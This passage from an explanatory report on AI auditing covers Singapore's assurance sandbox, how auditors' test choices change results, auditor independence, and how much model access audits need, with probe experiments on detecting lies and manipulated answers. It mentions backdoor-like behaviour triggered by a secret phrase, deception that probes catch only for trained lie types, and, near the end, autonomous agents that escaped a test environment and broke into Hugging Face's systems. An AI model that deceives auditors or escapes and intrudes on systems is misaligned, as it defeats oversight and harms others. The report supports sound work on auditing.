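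Participants were most often interested in the risks of poor accuracy and robustness, breaches of rules specific to the use, and unsafe content. Testers rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check the content of applications meant for outside users. Most wrote test questions for the particular use, and many added simulated conversations or deliberate attacks.

The auditors had good reasons to set the standard benchmarks aside. A benchmark tests a model's general knowledge or behaviour, but no public dataset contains a particular bank's fee for replacing a card. The risks also differ between applications, since a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an internal helpdesk. An application also has more parts that can fail than a model alone. If the bank's chatbot retrieves an old price list, it may give a wrong answer even though the model worked correctly. AI Verify Foundation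 therefore recommends testing intermediate steps as well as final answers.

This approach makes results harder to compare. If two banks each write their own questions, a score of 95% at one and 90% at the other doesn't show which chatbot is better. That matters little to a bank deciding whether to release its chatbot, but a regulator that wants to compare banks would need them to use some of the same questions.

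The pilot's rules allowed only technical testing, not checks on processes, so it can't show whether auditors neglect data governance or the environment. Testers most often evaluated results with human reviewers and LLM judges, and many participants warned that the LLM judges need controls.

In July 2025 the organisers turned the pilot into a continuing programme, which OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) lists as still active. The programme also matches organisations with testers and aims to inform future testing standards. According to Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*, it uses eleven governance principles, which the organisers have mapped to ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST. The organisers have also written a starter kit for testing, which EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, describes as voluntary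 guidelines.

### Newer findings on the quality of audits

Auditors who write their own tests make many choices that can change the result. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft, measured how often AI systems deceive users in conversation. The rate changed substantially with the structure of the dialogue, the simulated user, the judge and the amount of evidence required to count a reply as deceptive. Some of these choices changed which system ranked best. The researchers therefore attach a written specification of the choices to each rate. This lets a reader see whether a chatbot has improved or the auditor has changed the test, though it doesn't make the choices correct.

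An auditor also has to test the product that customers use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that answers to BBQ and another safety benchmark varied with how the testers accessed the model and whether web search was on. The study covered only one family of models, but tests of the bank's rented model alone may likewise not predict how the finished chatbot behaves.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed documents on AI audits, which described over 28 approaches to auditing 33 qualities. More than half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether an audit was an outside investigation or a company's own test.

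An auditor's independence also depends on who pays for the audit. Large accounting firms already audit online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) analyses four of their reports, including EY's on YouTube and KPMG's on TikTok. Mökander and colleagues warn that private auditors may be too lenient if they need the goodwill of the companies they audit to stay in business. A government agency would be more independent but could be slower.

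AI systems can also do some of the auditing. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) designed a process in which AI agents suggest prompts, flag possible failures and draft reports, while a person explores the system and reviews the findings. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes letting AI gather evidence but requiring a named person to issue the verdict. It also recommends reporting a detector's false alarms together with the failures it can detect, because a detector could catch every failure by flagging everything.

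### How much access an audit needs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that sending queries to a model and reading its answers is too little for a rigorous audit. They distinguish four forms of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries | Benchmarks and hand-written attacks |
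| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as word probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | The model's parameters and internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Stronger automated attacks; searches for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and internal test results | Checks on data governance and on the developer's methods |

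They argue that an auditor with only query access may miss a rare failure, such as harmful behaviour that a secret phrase triggers, because a model can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could test. The auditor also can't tell whether a safe answer comes from the model itself or from a filter that the developer could remove at any time. Finally, a developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying problem.

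White-box access helps with these problems. For example, an auditor can train a model a little further to find out whether it has lost a dangerous ability or merely learned to refuse. Documents also help by showing an auditor where to look.

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, mention trade secrets and the personal information that an auditor might see. Even with only query access, outsiders can extract training data, imitate a model or find ways around its restrictions. When lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than access to its source code, such as examining inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

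Proposed safeguards for developers include letting auditors run their own analyses on a model without being able to copy its parameters, having them work in a secure room, and binding them by contract. These measures reduce the risk of theft considerably, but help less when the training data contain personal information, because an auditor who inspects the data may still have to read some of it.

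Goyal and colleagues tested how much access helps with three auditing tasks. For each task, they trained small programs, called probes, to act as the auditor, and varied the access, the number of queries or examples, and the probe's size.

The first task was to estimate the gap in a classifier's predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the error of the larger probes by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. An auditor comparing the bank's answers to different groups should therefore ask for more queries before asking for the model's parameters.

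The second task was to detect a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they ranked a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes with access to only the classifier's final decisions scored about 0.5, however many queries they had. Scores rose as the probes were given more of the model's internal activity.

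For the third task, detecting lies by four language models, most of the benefit came from the first internal layer that the probe could see:

| What the probe had | Score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 examples, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 examples, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 examples, one internal layer | 0.98 |

But the probes were trained on models that testers had instructed to lie. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on this type of lie but averaged only 0.67 on other types. An auditor who relied on the 0.99 would greatly overestimate how many lies the method could catch in real use.

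These results support Casper and colleagues on deception and manipulation, but not on every metric. Query access can be enough for a bank that wants to know how often its chatbot misstates a fee, but ruling out hidden abilities or tracing a problem to the training data requires more access. The first two tasks used small classifiers with five input features, so the exact numbers may not carry over to large language models.

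Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company could negotiate with auditors to offer more queries instead of deeper access. This could work well for fairness, but it would not help an auditor who suspects that the company is manipulating its answers. More queries made no difference when the probe had access only to final decisions.

External investigators can have very limited access even after a serious incident. In a recent case, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers conducted the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.
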